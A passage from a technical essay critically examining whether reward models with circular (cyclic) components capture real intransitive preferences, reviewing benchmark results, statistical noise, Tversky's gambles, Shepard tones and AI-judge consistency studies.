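Comparing only two of the three pairs among three responses is not enough to determine their positions on a circle. Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C, by two to one each time. An equal-length disc model with λ = 0.80 can fit both results with gaps of either 60° or 120°, because the two angles have the same sine. The model predicts that A beats C by two to one if the gaps are 60°, but that C beats A by two to one if they are 120°. Raters therefore need to compare A and C to show whether the responses form a ranking or a loop.

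More responses per prompt provide more information about cycles. Okahara and colleagues explain that the log-odds split uniquely into a score part and a cyclic part if the comparisons cover every pair. For n responses, the score part has n − 1 free numbers and the cyclic part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. The last column below counts the unknowns in a score-plus-angle model with one circle, which are n − 1 score gaps, n − 1 angles and λ.

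| Responses | Pairs | Score part | Cyclic part | Unknowns in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 28 | 17 |

A prompt needs at least five responses before its own comparisons can determine the angles. With fewer, this model has more unknowns than pairs, so different sets of angles can fit equally well. Without a score, three responses can be enough if their lengths are equal.

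If the lengths can vary, the angles can't be determined from any number of responses. The disc-model formula gives an area, so doubling all distances in one direction and halving them at right angles to it leaves every log-odds unchanged. This can move A, B and C from 0°, 120° and 240° to 0°, 157° and 203°. The order around the circle and the results under the half-turn rule stay the same, so they are safer to interpret than the exact angles.

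Raters also have to judge the same pairs repeatedly. For the two-thirds loop, each pair needs about 13 votes before the cycle sum is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If the majorities are only 55%, each pair needs about 134 votes. Searching through many triples requires more votes per pair, because some triples will look cyclic by chance. The votes should also be separate judgements, not parts of one rater's ranking.

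When votes are scarce, a model can include a prior that cycles are weak. Okahara and colleagues use a horseshoe prior, which pulls small cyclic effects strongly towards zero but shrinks large ones much less. The fit then stays close to a ranking unless there is clear evidence of cycles in the votes.

### One compared pair per prompt

Many preference datasets have just one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt. With only two responses, the cyclic part has no free parameters, so a score can reproduce the result for any single prompt. A network can learn about cycles only by combining comparisons from different prompts.

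Suppose raters tend to choose concise answers over detailed ones on some prompts, detailed over friendly on others, and friendly over concise on the rest. A network that recognises the three styles can place them around a circle and predict that preferences will form a loop on a new prompt. This prediction assumes that the styles compare in the same way on every prompt, which the data cannot confirm.

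Two different situations would produce the same data. In the first, raters disagree in the same way on every prompt, and their majorities form the two-thirds loop. In the second, all raters agree on a ranking for each prompt, but the ranking varies between prompts. The ranking is A, B, C on a third of the prompts, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. If we collect one vote on one pair for each prompt, then in both situations A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time and C beats A two-thirds of the time.

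If the ranking that applies can't be inferred from the prompt, a disc model predicts the votes better than a score in both situations, even though no prompt in the second has a loop. If it can be inferred, a scalar reward model can learn to score the styles differently for different prompts and predict every vote correctly. Better predictions from a disc model therefore don't prove that preferences are cyclic.

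Even 80,000 comparisons, about the number Zhang and colleagues trained on, could not separate the two situations if each comparison came from a different prompt. Adding a second rater's vote on the same pair and prompt would help, because two raters would agree 56% of the time in the first situation and always in the second. If raters disagree, collecting enough votes on all three pairs for the same prompt would show whether the majority preferences form a loop.

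## Do reward models with a circular part predict preferences better?

Reward models with a circular part predict preferences better on tests built from preference cycles. On ordinary benchmarks the gains are mostly one or two points, and they cannot come from representing cycles among the test answers, because those benchmarks contain no cycles. Neither the General Preference Model nor the score-plus-angle model has been tested on cycles in human votes in published work by its developers.

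### Cycles built by switching criteria

Zhang and colleagues made their cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, not people, rated several answers to each prompt. The ratings cover instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers looked for three answers to one prompt where A scored higher than B on one criterion, B scored higher than C on another, and a further switch of criterion put C above A. They then recorded these results as plain preferences, without telling the model which criterion applied to which pair. Leaving out each of the four criteria in turn gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances. On each one they trained a Bradley-Terry model and a General Preference Model, both starting from Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google:

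| Criteria, in the order of the cycle | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but three of the four are closer to the highest accuracy a score can achieve, which is 66.7% if the test includes every pair in each cycle. A result of 62.4% would mean that the scores followed the direction of the cycle for about 87% of the triples and ran against it for the rest. The loss doesn't favor either direction, because the best Bradley-Terry fit to a balanced cycle gives all three items the same score. Tiny leftover differences between the scores then determine the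 accuracy.

The 100% score shows that the model can store cycles, as the mathematics predicts, but it is weak evidence about how the model would do on new prompts. Zhang and colleagues took the test pairs from the training dataset and say only that they differed from the training pairs. If the test had consisted of the third pair of each cycle, with the other two in training, a scalar model that had learned those two would have got every third pair wrong, which does not match the reported figures. Training also made 50 passes through the data, and a network with two billion parameters can memorise a few hundred examples in far fewer.

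There is a deeper problem with the labels. Zhang and colleagues print the ratings for three answers to a prompt about the history of an arts centre in Mississippi:

| Answer | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness and C beats A on helpfulness, which makes a cycle. But B also beats A on truthfulness, A beats C on honesty and C beats B on helpfulness, which makes a cycle in the opposite direction from the same ratings. Whoever chooses the criterion for each pair therefore creates the cycle and decides its direction. Adding up all four ratings instead gives an ordinary ranking, with C at 17, A at 14 and B at 13.

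Zhang and colleagues present this example as a cycle that can arise without changing the criteria. They suggest that some evaluators might prefer A to B for its accuracy, others B to C for discussing the right institution, and others C to A for its thoroughness. These are possible reasons rather than recorded votes, and the reason still changes from pair to pair.

### A cycle with a clear winner

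Huang and colleagues used the same ratings for a harder test. They gave each cycle of three a fourth answer that outscored the others on all the chosen criteria. The result is a dominated cycle, which a single plane cannot represent.

Their models learned it in two stages, with accuracy rising first from about 50% to about 75% and then to 100%. You would expect 75% from a model that has found only the best answer, because it gets the three pairs with that answer right and, on average, half of the other three, or 4.5 out of 6.

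The General Preference Model with one plane never learned the cycle, although it could have got five of the six pairs right. Reversing just one of the dominant answer's wins produces a pattern that fits on a circle, but one plane can't fit all six pairs. A plain score can also get at most five right, by ranking the dominant answer first and the other three in the order of the cycle.

A General Preference Model with two planes can represent this mixture of ranking and cycle, but it took longer to find the best answer and ended with lower accuracy than both score-plus-angle models, one of which had only a score and one plane. Since both designs can represent the pattern, the difference must come from training. This is the best evidence so far that a separate score makes such a mixture easier to learn, but it is still thin. Huang and colleagues describe the learning stages without giving exact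 final accuracies or the size of the dataset, and the cycles again come from switching criteria.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Both groups also trained on about 80,000 general-purpose comparisons from the Skywork collection and tested on standard benchmarks. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer, in four sections called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. A reward model passes a prompt if it ranks the better answer first. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because most of its 1,865 prompts have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds on those prompts only a quarter of the time.

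The first column of results below is from Zhang and colleagues. The other two are from Huang and colleagues, who retrained all the models themselves. Llama-3.1-8B is a larger language model from Meta.

| Base model | Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench, retrained | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Bradley-Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 | 55.93 |
| | One plane | 80.33 | 80.99 | 55.32 |
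| | Two planes | 80.43 | 80.79 | 56.40 |
| | Three planes | 82.29 | – | – |
| | Score and one plane | – | 82.20 | 57.63 |
| | Score and two planes | – | 81.78 | 57.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bradley-Terry | 90.56 | 90.46 | 70.10 |
| | One plane | 91.37 | 91.14 | 70.08 |
| | Two planes | 91.60 | 91.08 | 69.69 |
| | Four planes | 91.90 | – | – |
| | Score and one plane | – | 91.84 | 70.95 |
| | Score and two planes | – | 91.99 | 70.67 |

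The headline result for the General Preference Model is a gain of 7.44 points on Gemma-2B, from 74.85 to 82.29. Most of that gain disappears on retraining. The one-plane model scored almost the same both times, but the Bradley-Terry model improved by nearly five points, so the one-plane model's lead fell from 5.5 points to 1.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, the lead was small both times, at 0.8 points and then 0.7.

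A difference in tuning may explain the weak first baseline. Zhang and colleagues divide their own model's log-odds by the tuned value of 0.1, but the Bradley-Terry loss they give has no divisor. Huang and colleagues divide by 0.1 for every model. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies each gap in scores by ten, so the same learning rate can move the predictions much further.

The Gemma-2B Bradley-Terry model improved most in the Chat section, from 67% correct in the first test to 82% after retraining. This also looks more like the result of a poorly trained baseline than a limit of single scores, because many of the Chat pairs are lopsided. Some set answers from GPT-4 Turbo against those of Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and others set answers rated 10 against answers rated 1. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that their model gains most in Chat and Chat Hard because preferences there may be more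 nuanced.

On RewardBench 2, the General Preference Model has no clear advantage over Bradley-Terry. With one plane it scored slightly lower on both base models, and with two planes it scored higher on one and lower on the other. Only the score-plus-angle model beat Bradley-Terry on both, by 1.70 points on Gemma-2B and 0.85 on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why these benchmarks cannot reward a cycle

RewardBench has only two responses per prompt, too few for a cycle. RewardBench 2 usually has four, but it only compares the correct answer with each wrong one, so scoring the correct answer 1 and the others 0 would get every comparison right.

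In its Ties section, by contrast, each prompt has several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. These comparisons can form loops if their direction is ignored, but each one prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, so they can't form a preference cycle. A scalar reward model could in principle score 100% on both benchmarks.

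This is by design. Malik and colleagues prefer tests of correctness because human and model preferences are subjective. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on older human-preference test sets to 60–70%, and they give those sets half weight in their overall score. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues leave those sets out of their averages. These choices make the benchmarks cleaner, but disagreement between people is what produced the loop among A, B and C.

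Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite their model's performance on Ties in their abstract as evidence that it handles complex preferences well. Ties has 102 prompts, so each prompt changes the score by 0.98 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, their model scored 74.51% and Bradley-Terry 73.53%, a difference of one prompt. On Gemma-2B, the difference was two prompts. A model that gives each answer a single score can also easily avoid preferring one correct answer over another, since it only has to score them equally.

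Cycles in the training data could still matter indirectly, because fitting them can distort a scalar model's scores for other responses, just as an uneven mix of wins made Bradley-Terry put the wrong player first. An angle term could fit the cyclic part and make the scalar score more accurate. That would be a real benefit of circular structure, and it could improve results even on a benchmark without cycles. However, several things unrelated to cycles could produce the same improvement.

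### How much of the gain is noise?

Neither group reports repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show how much a score varies by chance. The ablations, in which researchers remove one component at a time, are a rough substitute.

Huang and colleagues tested four score-plus-angle models on RewardBench 2, along with three variants of each that lack either the gate, the clipping of the score or the fixed length of the positions. Of these 16 models, 15 beat the Bradley-Terry model with the same base. To avoid picking the best one, we can average the eight models for each base, which gives a mean gain of 1.1 points on Gemma-2B and 0.6 on Llama-3.1-8B. The scores of models with the same base have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. All eight comparisons for each base use a single Bradley-Terry run, so an unlucky run would raise all eight gains. If Bradley-Terry runs vary as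 much as these models do, the Gemma-2B gain is probably more than luck in training, but the Llama-3.1-8B gain could easily be luck.

The limited number of prompts adds further uncertainty. The RewardBench 2 average gives equal weight to six sections, and three of them, including Ties, have fewer than 200 prompts each. Even if two models differ on only 10% of prompts, with one right and the other wrong, the standard error of the gap between their averages is about 0.9 points, as large as the Llama-3.1-8B gain. That gain is also uneven across sections. The model with a score and one plane was nearly four points better than Bradley-Terry at spotting factual errors and at recognising on-topic answers, but more than four points worse at mathematics.

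Choosing the best size after seeing the results inflates the headline figures. Zhang and colleagues tried four sizes for each base model, and the best had three planes for one and four for the other. They tried only one version of the Bradley-Terry model. Even if the four sizes are equally good, the highest of their scores will on average be about one standard deviation above their true level. In the ablations on Llama-3.1-8B, 16 variants of the General Preference Model scored between 90.18 and 91.90 depending on design details. That spread is wider than the reported gain of 1.34, and three of the variants scored below Bradley-Terry.

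The components don't have consistent effects. Removing the gate lowered the result of the smaller score-plus-angle model on Gemma-2B by 1.14 points but raised that of the larger one on Llama-3.1-8B by 0.37. The best Llama-3.1-8B result, 71.25, came from a model without the fixed length. Adding a second plane to the score-plus-angle model lowered its average in three of the four comparisons in the table.

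### Other explanations for the gain

The added layers have few parameters compared with the billions in the base model, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain much. A change in how the model trains is a more plausible explanation. For example, the gate lets the model make more cautious predictions on some prompts than on others. If the labels for certain kinds of prompt are noisy, this caution could keep them from distorting what the rest of the network learns, whether or not the labels contain cycles.

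Huang and colleagues also clip their model's score but not Bradley-Terry's. They tested their model without clipping, but the comparison would have been cleaner if they had also tested Bradley-Terry with it.

The angle term may also be acting as a second score, since the average position in one trained model was 0.53 from the centre. If we ignore the gate and assume the positions are spread equally in all directions around their average, about 43% of the squared angle term is a difference of scores and the other 57% is cyclic. On a benchmark without cycles, the difference of scores is more likely to help than the cyclic part.

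Results from Malik and colleagues suggest that ordinary training choices can match the gain. They trained Bradley-Terry models on Llama-3.1-8B with Skywork data, trying several learning rates and training lengths, and the best scored 70.5 on RewardBench 2. They score the Ties section with a weighted formula, while Huang and colleagues appear to use plain accuracy, since their figures all correspond to whole numbers of prompts. It is therefore fairer to leave that section out. The average over the other five sections is 70.3 for this Bradley-Terry model and 70.2 for the best full score-plus-angle model. Picking the best of many runs inflates the Bradley-Terry model's score, but the circular model shows no advantage over a well-tuned Bradley-Terry model.

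Other choices made a larger difference. Adding a second collection of comparisons raised the Bradley-Terry model's result from 70.5 to 72.8. With the Skywork data alone, the result ranged from 64.5 to 70.5 across five base models of similar size.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would need several people to separately judge every pair among at least five responses to each prompt. The test prompts should be new to the models. Researchers would use a third set of prompts to choose the number of planes, give every model the same tuning effort and repeat each run with several seeds.

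The most important addition is a control that has all the same parts as the score-plus-angle model but cannot form a cycle. Write v and w for the positions of two responses and v × w for v₁w₂ − v₂w₁, as before. The control replaces the angle term in each plane with a comparison to a fixed direction u:

```
score-plus-angle model:  scale × (v × w)
control:                 scale × [ (v × u) - (w × u) ]
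```

The control keeps the extra layers, the fixed length and the gate, but its angle term is a difference between two numbers, one for each response. For any prompt, the model can therefore only rank the responses. If it predicts preferences as well as the score-plus-angle model, the gain does not come from cycles.

As a second check, researchers could fit a Bradley-Terry model to the human votes, simulate new votes from it for the same pairs, and train both kinds of model on the simulated votes. These votes would have no cyclic part except by chance, so any lead that the score-plus-angle model keeps must come from easier training.

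The results should also report the gain separately for cyclic triples and for the rest. Half of the votes on the test prompts can be used to identify the cyclic triples, and the other half to measure the loss on each group. Using the same votes for both would give a model credit for matching cycles that appeared by chance. A model that has learned about cycles should improve mainly on the cyclic triples and predict the direction of the cycles correctly more than half the time.

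Such a test doesn't have to be huge. On a two-thirds loop, predicting the true probabilities is better than predicting a tie by 0.057 nats per vote. Suppose one triple in twenty is a loop of this kind, and the circular model predicts the true probabilities on those triples and does no worse on the others. Its gain would then be two standard errors above zero with about 2,750 test votes. If only one triple in a hundred is such a loop, it would take about 14,000.

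## How often do human preferences form real cycles?

The number of votes such a test needs depends on how common real cycles are, and nobody appears to have published an estimate for people comparing a language model's answers. Cycles are easy to find in raw votes, but chance alone produces many of them. A real cycle would remain no matter how many more votes raters cast.

### How noise makes cycles

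If three responses are equally good and every choice is a coin flip, one vote per pair produces a cycle 25% of the time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) counts 27 possible outcomes when raters may also call a tie. Only 13 fit a ranking, so a rater who picks at random among win, loss and tie is inconsistent 52% of the time. Some of these inconsistencies are mild, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C.

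Clear differences in quality reduce the problem without removing it. Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time and A to C 90% of the time. These rates fit Bradley-Terry exactly, because the odds of 3 and 3 multiply to 9. Single votes still form a loop 11% of the time:

```
0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.1125
```

A real loop does not stand out much from this background. In the two-thirds loop, single votes form a cycle 33% of the time, only eight points more often than coin flips do. The difference becomes clear when several people vote on each pair and the majority decides:

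| True preferences | One vote per pair | Three votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Ranking with rates of 75%, 75% and 90% | 11% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Two-thirds loop | 33% | 42% | 63% |

Collecting more votes per pair removes chance cycles when the responses have a clear ranking, and makes real cycles show up more often. Extra votes don't reduce chance cycles among responses that are exactly equal, so a dataset with many near-ties can keep a high cycle rate even with several votes per pair.

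### How noisy are human votes?

People often disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer was written with access to personal information about them, and the other was written without it. Three days later, ten of these people repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their old choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

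A short calculation turns this into a cycle rate. Suppose a rater has a fixed ranking and picks the higher-ranked response with probability p in every pair. Then

```
two votes on one pair disagree:   2 × p × (1 - p)
votes on three pairs form a loop: p × p × (1 - p) + (1 - p) × (1 - p) × p
                                = p × (1 - p)
```

The expected cycle rate is half the disagreement rate. Agreement of 68% corresponds to a probability of 0.8 that each choice matches the person's ranking, so a person this inconsistent would produce cycles on 16% of triples despite having a ranking. For the slight preferences, the expected cycle rate is 21%.

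These numbers are rough because ten people is a small sample, and some may have changed their minds over the three days. The scale also had a middle option, so some of the choices that weren't repeated may have changed to ties.

Votes from different people are noisy too, including those in MT-Bench. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), two people who both named a winner agreed 81% of the time on the first answer in a conversation and 82% on the second. By the same calculation, single votes from such people would form loops on about 9% of triples even if everyone shared one ranking. Many of the votes were weakly held. When people saw a GPT-4 judgement that differed from their own, they found it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time.

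A reported cycle rate of 10% or 15% therefore says little until someone compares it with the rate that noise would produce.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that one person can have circular preferences is an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. It used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
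| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning as a shaded part of a wheel, where a difference of 1/24 is hard to see. Tversky expected people to ignore such small differences and choose the larger prize, preferring gamble 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. The difference in chances between gambles 1 and 5 is obvious, so he expected people to prefer 5 for its better chance, forming a cycle.

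Tversky first tested 18 students, picked eight who seemed inclined towards circular preferences, and had each of them judge every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight showed the predicted pattern. Because Tversky selected these participants and designed the gambles to bring out circular preferences, the experiment does not show how common such preferences are.

Even this pattern does not always fit on a circle. If a person ignores differences of up to 2/24 or 3/24, all ten results obey the half-turn rule. If the person ignores only differences of 1/24, gambles 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle and gamble 5 beats all three, so the cycle is dominated.

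### Do the gambles show a cycle in one person's mind?

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky's statistical test was too lenient. With a corrected test, only one of Tversky's eight participants had a significant cycle in their majority choices.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection in 2011. Tversky treated a person as intransitive if the options they chose more often in each pair formed a loop. But a person could have a consistent ranking at every moment and still produce such a loop if that ranking changed over time. The Condorcet example produces a loop in the same way, except that the rankings differ between three groups of raters instead of over time.

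They proposed a stricter test. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a loop, so the average over any mixture of rankings cannot exceed two either:

```
P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2
```

In the two-thirds loop, the three choice rates add up to exactly 2, the most that changing rankings can produce. For five options, checking that no triple exceeds this limit in either direction is a complete test of whether changing rankings could explain the choices. The test is strict, because only about 5% of all possible combinations of choice rates pass.

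Regenwetter and his colleagues applied this approach to Tversky's data and reviewed more than 20 other studies that claimed to find intransitive choices in people or animals. Many of the results were consistent with changing rankings. They also ran a new experiment in which 18 people judged gambles like Tversky's, again with 20 choices per pair. Nearly all of those results were also consistent with changing rankings.

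Michael Birnbaum replied that a test based only on choice rates can miss real cycles. For example, a person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in half of the sessions, and the reverse in the other half. Every choice rate would be 50%, so the person would pass the test without ever having a consistent ranking. The test also assumes that repeated choices are independent, as if the person drew a fresh ranking each time. In a 2012 reanalysis, Birnbaum found significant departures from this assumption in eight of the 18 people. Regenwetter and other colleagues answered that the false-alarm rate of Birnbaum's tests was unknown and that the results did not replicate within the same person.

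The dispute leaves little firm evidence of stable cycles in individuals' preferences, but does not rule them out. Recording each person's combination of choices, as well as how often each response wins, would help settle the dispute.

The inequality is also useful for preference data pooled from many raters. If the three majorities in a loop average more than two-thirds, no mixture of consistent rankings can explain them, so some raters must have made cyclic judgements. With 75% majorities, about 36 votes per pair would put their sum two standard errors above the limit. With majorities of two-thirds or less, no number of votes could rule out a mixture of rankings.

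### Tones that keep rising

Hearing provides the clearest case of circular judgement. In 1964, the psychologist Roger Shepard built tones from many pure notes spaced an octave apart, loudest in the middle of the range and too quiet to hear at both ends. Raising every note by a semitone while keeping this loudness pattern fixed gives a tone that sounds slightly higher. After 12 such steps, each note has moved to where its neighbour began, so the final tone is the same as the first, even though every step sounded like a rise.

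The 12 tones can be placed around a circle, 30° apart. When listeners hear two tones in a row, they tend to match each note in the first with the nearest note in the second. Moving up four semitones therefore sounds like a rise, but moving up eight sounds like a fall of four. Listeners judge by the shorter way round the circle, which is the half-turn rule with "sounds lower than" in place of "beats". So C sounds lower than E, E lower than G sharp, and G sharp lower than C.

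Tones on opposite sides of the circle are six semitones apart in both directions, so the rule doesn't determine a direction. Diana Deutsch reported in 1986 that some listeners hear such a pair as rising and others hear the same pair as falling.

The tones also test the sine formula that disc models use. One semitone is 30° and five semitones are 150°, and these angles have the same sine, so an equal-length disc model predicts that listeners are equally sure about both. Shepard's listeners agreed almost unanimously about small steps but became divided as the steps approached half an octave. The sine formula can therefore be wrong about how often a tone wins even when the half-turn rule correctly predicts which one does. The random-cut model comes closer to the listeners' judgements, predicting 92% for one semitone and 58% for five.

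No similar circle is known for text. Shepard's tones are heard as a circle because their design removes overall pitch height and leaves only position within the octave. The qualities that raters usually consider, such as accuracy, length or politeness, run from less to more without returning to the start. Different raters might prefer different amounts of them, but such disagreement doesn't make any one person's perception circular.

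### Why preference datasets rarely show human cycles

A dataset can reveal a loop among three responses to one prompt only if people compared all three pairs separately. Most datasets don't record such comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but at least 95% of them come from SHP-2, a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 counts one comment as preferred to another if the first was posted later but has a higher score from readers' votes. Each preference therefore compares two vote totals, and these comparisons can't form a loop if the totals were recorded at the same time.

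HelpSteer2, another common dataset, contains human ratings from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A single rater's scores on one quality always give a ranking, possibly with ties, like the rankings collected for InstructGPT.

| Dataset | What people provided | Can it show a loop for one prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Rankings of four to nine responses | Only by combining raters |
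| HelpSteer2 | Ratings from 0 to 4 | Only by combining raters |
| SHP-2 | Votes for individual comments | No |
| Chatbot Arena | One vote on one pair per conversation | No |
| MT-Bench | Votes on pairs from six responses | Yes |

Data cleaning can remove some of the cycles that remain. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive, but its method for building training data treats cycles as inconsistencies. If a cycle contradicts a reward model trained to match trusted human judgements, the method corrects the labels or gives them less weight. This may well remove more mistakes than real cycles, but nobody can tell from the cleaned data how common either was.

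MT-Bench is the best candidate for counting cycles, although its human votes are sparse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the benchmark's 160 prompts with six responses each, which make 2,400 pairs. People voted on 1,814 of these pairs, and only 961 have more than one vote. If the missing pairs are spread at random, about 1,400 of the 3,200 triples of responses have votes on all three pairs.

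MT-Bench probably has too few votes to detect a small share of real cycles. Suppose noise alone produces loops on 9.5% of triples, and in one triple in twenty people really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. The overall loop rate would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. The standard error is at least 0.8 points, and the noise rate is uncertain by more than that. Wang and colleagues mention the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences, and MT-Bench cannot serve as one without more votes.

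Xing found a small cyclic part in Chatbot Arena's votes. Those votes can form cycles only among language models, so the finding does not show whether preferences among answers to a single prompt ever form a cycle.

### AI judges are a different case

Developers often ask a language model to compare answers in place of a person, and researchers have measured how often these AI judges contradict themselves. The results describe the models' preferences but can be mistaken for evidence about human ones, particularly when the judge works on a dataset of human votes. Jahan and colleagues asked three models to compare answers from their collection and found cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of the triples they could test.

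*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used answers from UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues used MT-Bench and Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt.

| Study | AI judge | Answers | Inconsistent triples |
|---|---|---|---|
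| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | LFQA-HP-1M | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 Scout | LFQA-HP-1M | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 Flash | LFQA-HP-1M | 15.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% |
| | Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, averaged | Nectar | 2.0% |
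| | GPT-4o, averaged | MT-Bench | 0.3–0.7% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, averaged | MT-Bench | 2.3–4.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, not averaged | MT-Bench | 21.8–23.4% |

The last two rows use the same judge and the same answers, so the difference between them comes from the method. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, often changes its choice when the two answers swap places in the prompt. In the row without averaging, Wang and colleagues took its most likely choice for each order and called the pair a tie if the two choices disagreed. In the row with averaging, they averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer across both orders, which preserved how strongly it favoured each answer. The failure rate fell by more than four-fifths. Some of the failures without averaging were not loops, because the test also counts certain patterns with ties, of a kind that Amidei shows is common by chance.

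The rates also fall as the judges get better at telling answers apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to the 25% that coin flips produce, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell which answers were better. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models that wrote the answers were of similar quality. All these judges are several generations old by late 2026, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current judges.

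When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 language models. A few cycles appeared when they randomised the order of the answers and asked only once. Pooling judgements can therefore hide individual inconsistencies as well as create new ones.

Noise does not fully explain intransitive choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between items in four sets of 50. They then simulated votes from a statistical model in which a larger gap in average win rates always makes a win more likely. The real choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated ones, even when the prompt wording and item order stayed the same. Not all of these violations were necessarily loops, because a ranking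 with win rates of 55%, 55% and 90% can also violate this condition, as in the three-player example where Elo put the wrong player first.

One of the four sets consisted of questions about which of two American cities has more people. The true answers cannot form a cycle, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B violated strong stochastic transitivity in 5.7% of triples, and in 13.8% of those that included Denver. Chawla and colleagues found that the model's choices ranked Denver near the top in some cases and near the bottom in others. An AI judge's inconsistency can therefore come from unstable knowledge rather than a conflict between values. A reward model that learned such a cycle from AI-generated labels would be learning the judge's mistakes.

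The rate of inconsistency also depends on the standard of judgement. Tripathi and colleagues found that when the judge considered only how well an answer followed instructions, the rate fell from 10.8% to 8.5% for the smaller Llama model and from 7.6% to 6.0% for the larger one. Amidei similarly points out that a broad question such as "which is better?" lets human raters switch criteria between pairs. This can create a loop, as it did with the UltraFeedback ratings.

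### Pooled votes can form any pattern

Even if a large study found many real cycles in majority preferences, that would not be evidence that responses lie on a circle. In 1953, the mathematician David McGarvey proved that majority voting can produce any tournament, including cyclic ones, when every voter has a consistent ranking.

The proof gives a recipe. For each pair in which X should beat Y, add two voters. One ranks X first, Y second and the remaining items after them in any order. The other puts the remaining items first, in the reverse order, and then X and Y. With A and B as the pair, the two rankings are

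```
Voter 1:  A, B, C, D
Voter 2:  D, C, A, B
```

Suppose two voters both prefer response A to response B but disagree about every other pair of responses, so their votes on those other pairs cancel out. Repeating this for all six pairs among four responses takes 12 voters. The intended winner of each pair gets two votes from the voters assigned to that pair and one from each of the other five sets of two voters, so it wins by 7 to 5. The same method can produce a ranking, a circle or a dominated cycle.

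The majorities in McGarvey's construction are small, and they shrink as responses are added. With nine responses, it needs 72 voters, and every result is 37 to 35. The inequality from the gambles experiments also applies, so no loop can have majorities that average more than two-thirds. Within that limit, people whose individual rankings are consistent can together produce a loop of any shape.

Real groups contain people with different rankings, but such a mixture need not produce a cycle. Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in a crash. About three rankings described the votes best. One accounted for 59% of choices and protected children and pregnant women; another accounted for 26% and protected doctors and executives.

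### Counting sets of four responses

Counting loops among three responses cannot reveal a circle, however many votes there are. If responses sit at random points on a circle, the half-turn rule makes 25% of triples cyclic, which is exactly the rate for coin flips. Sets of four do separate the two, because a circle never produces a dominated cycle:

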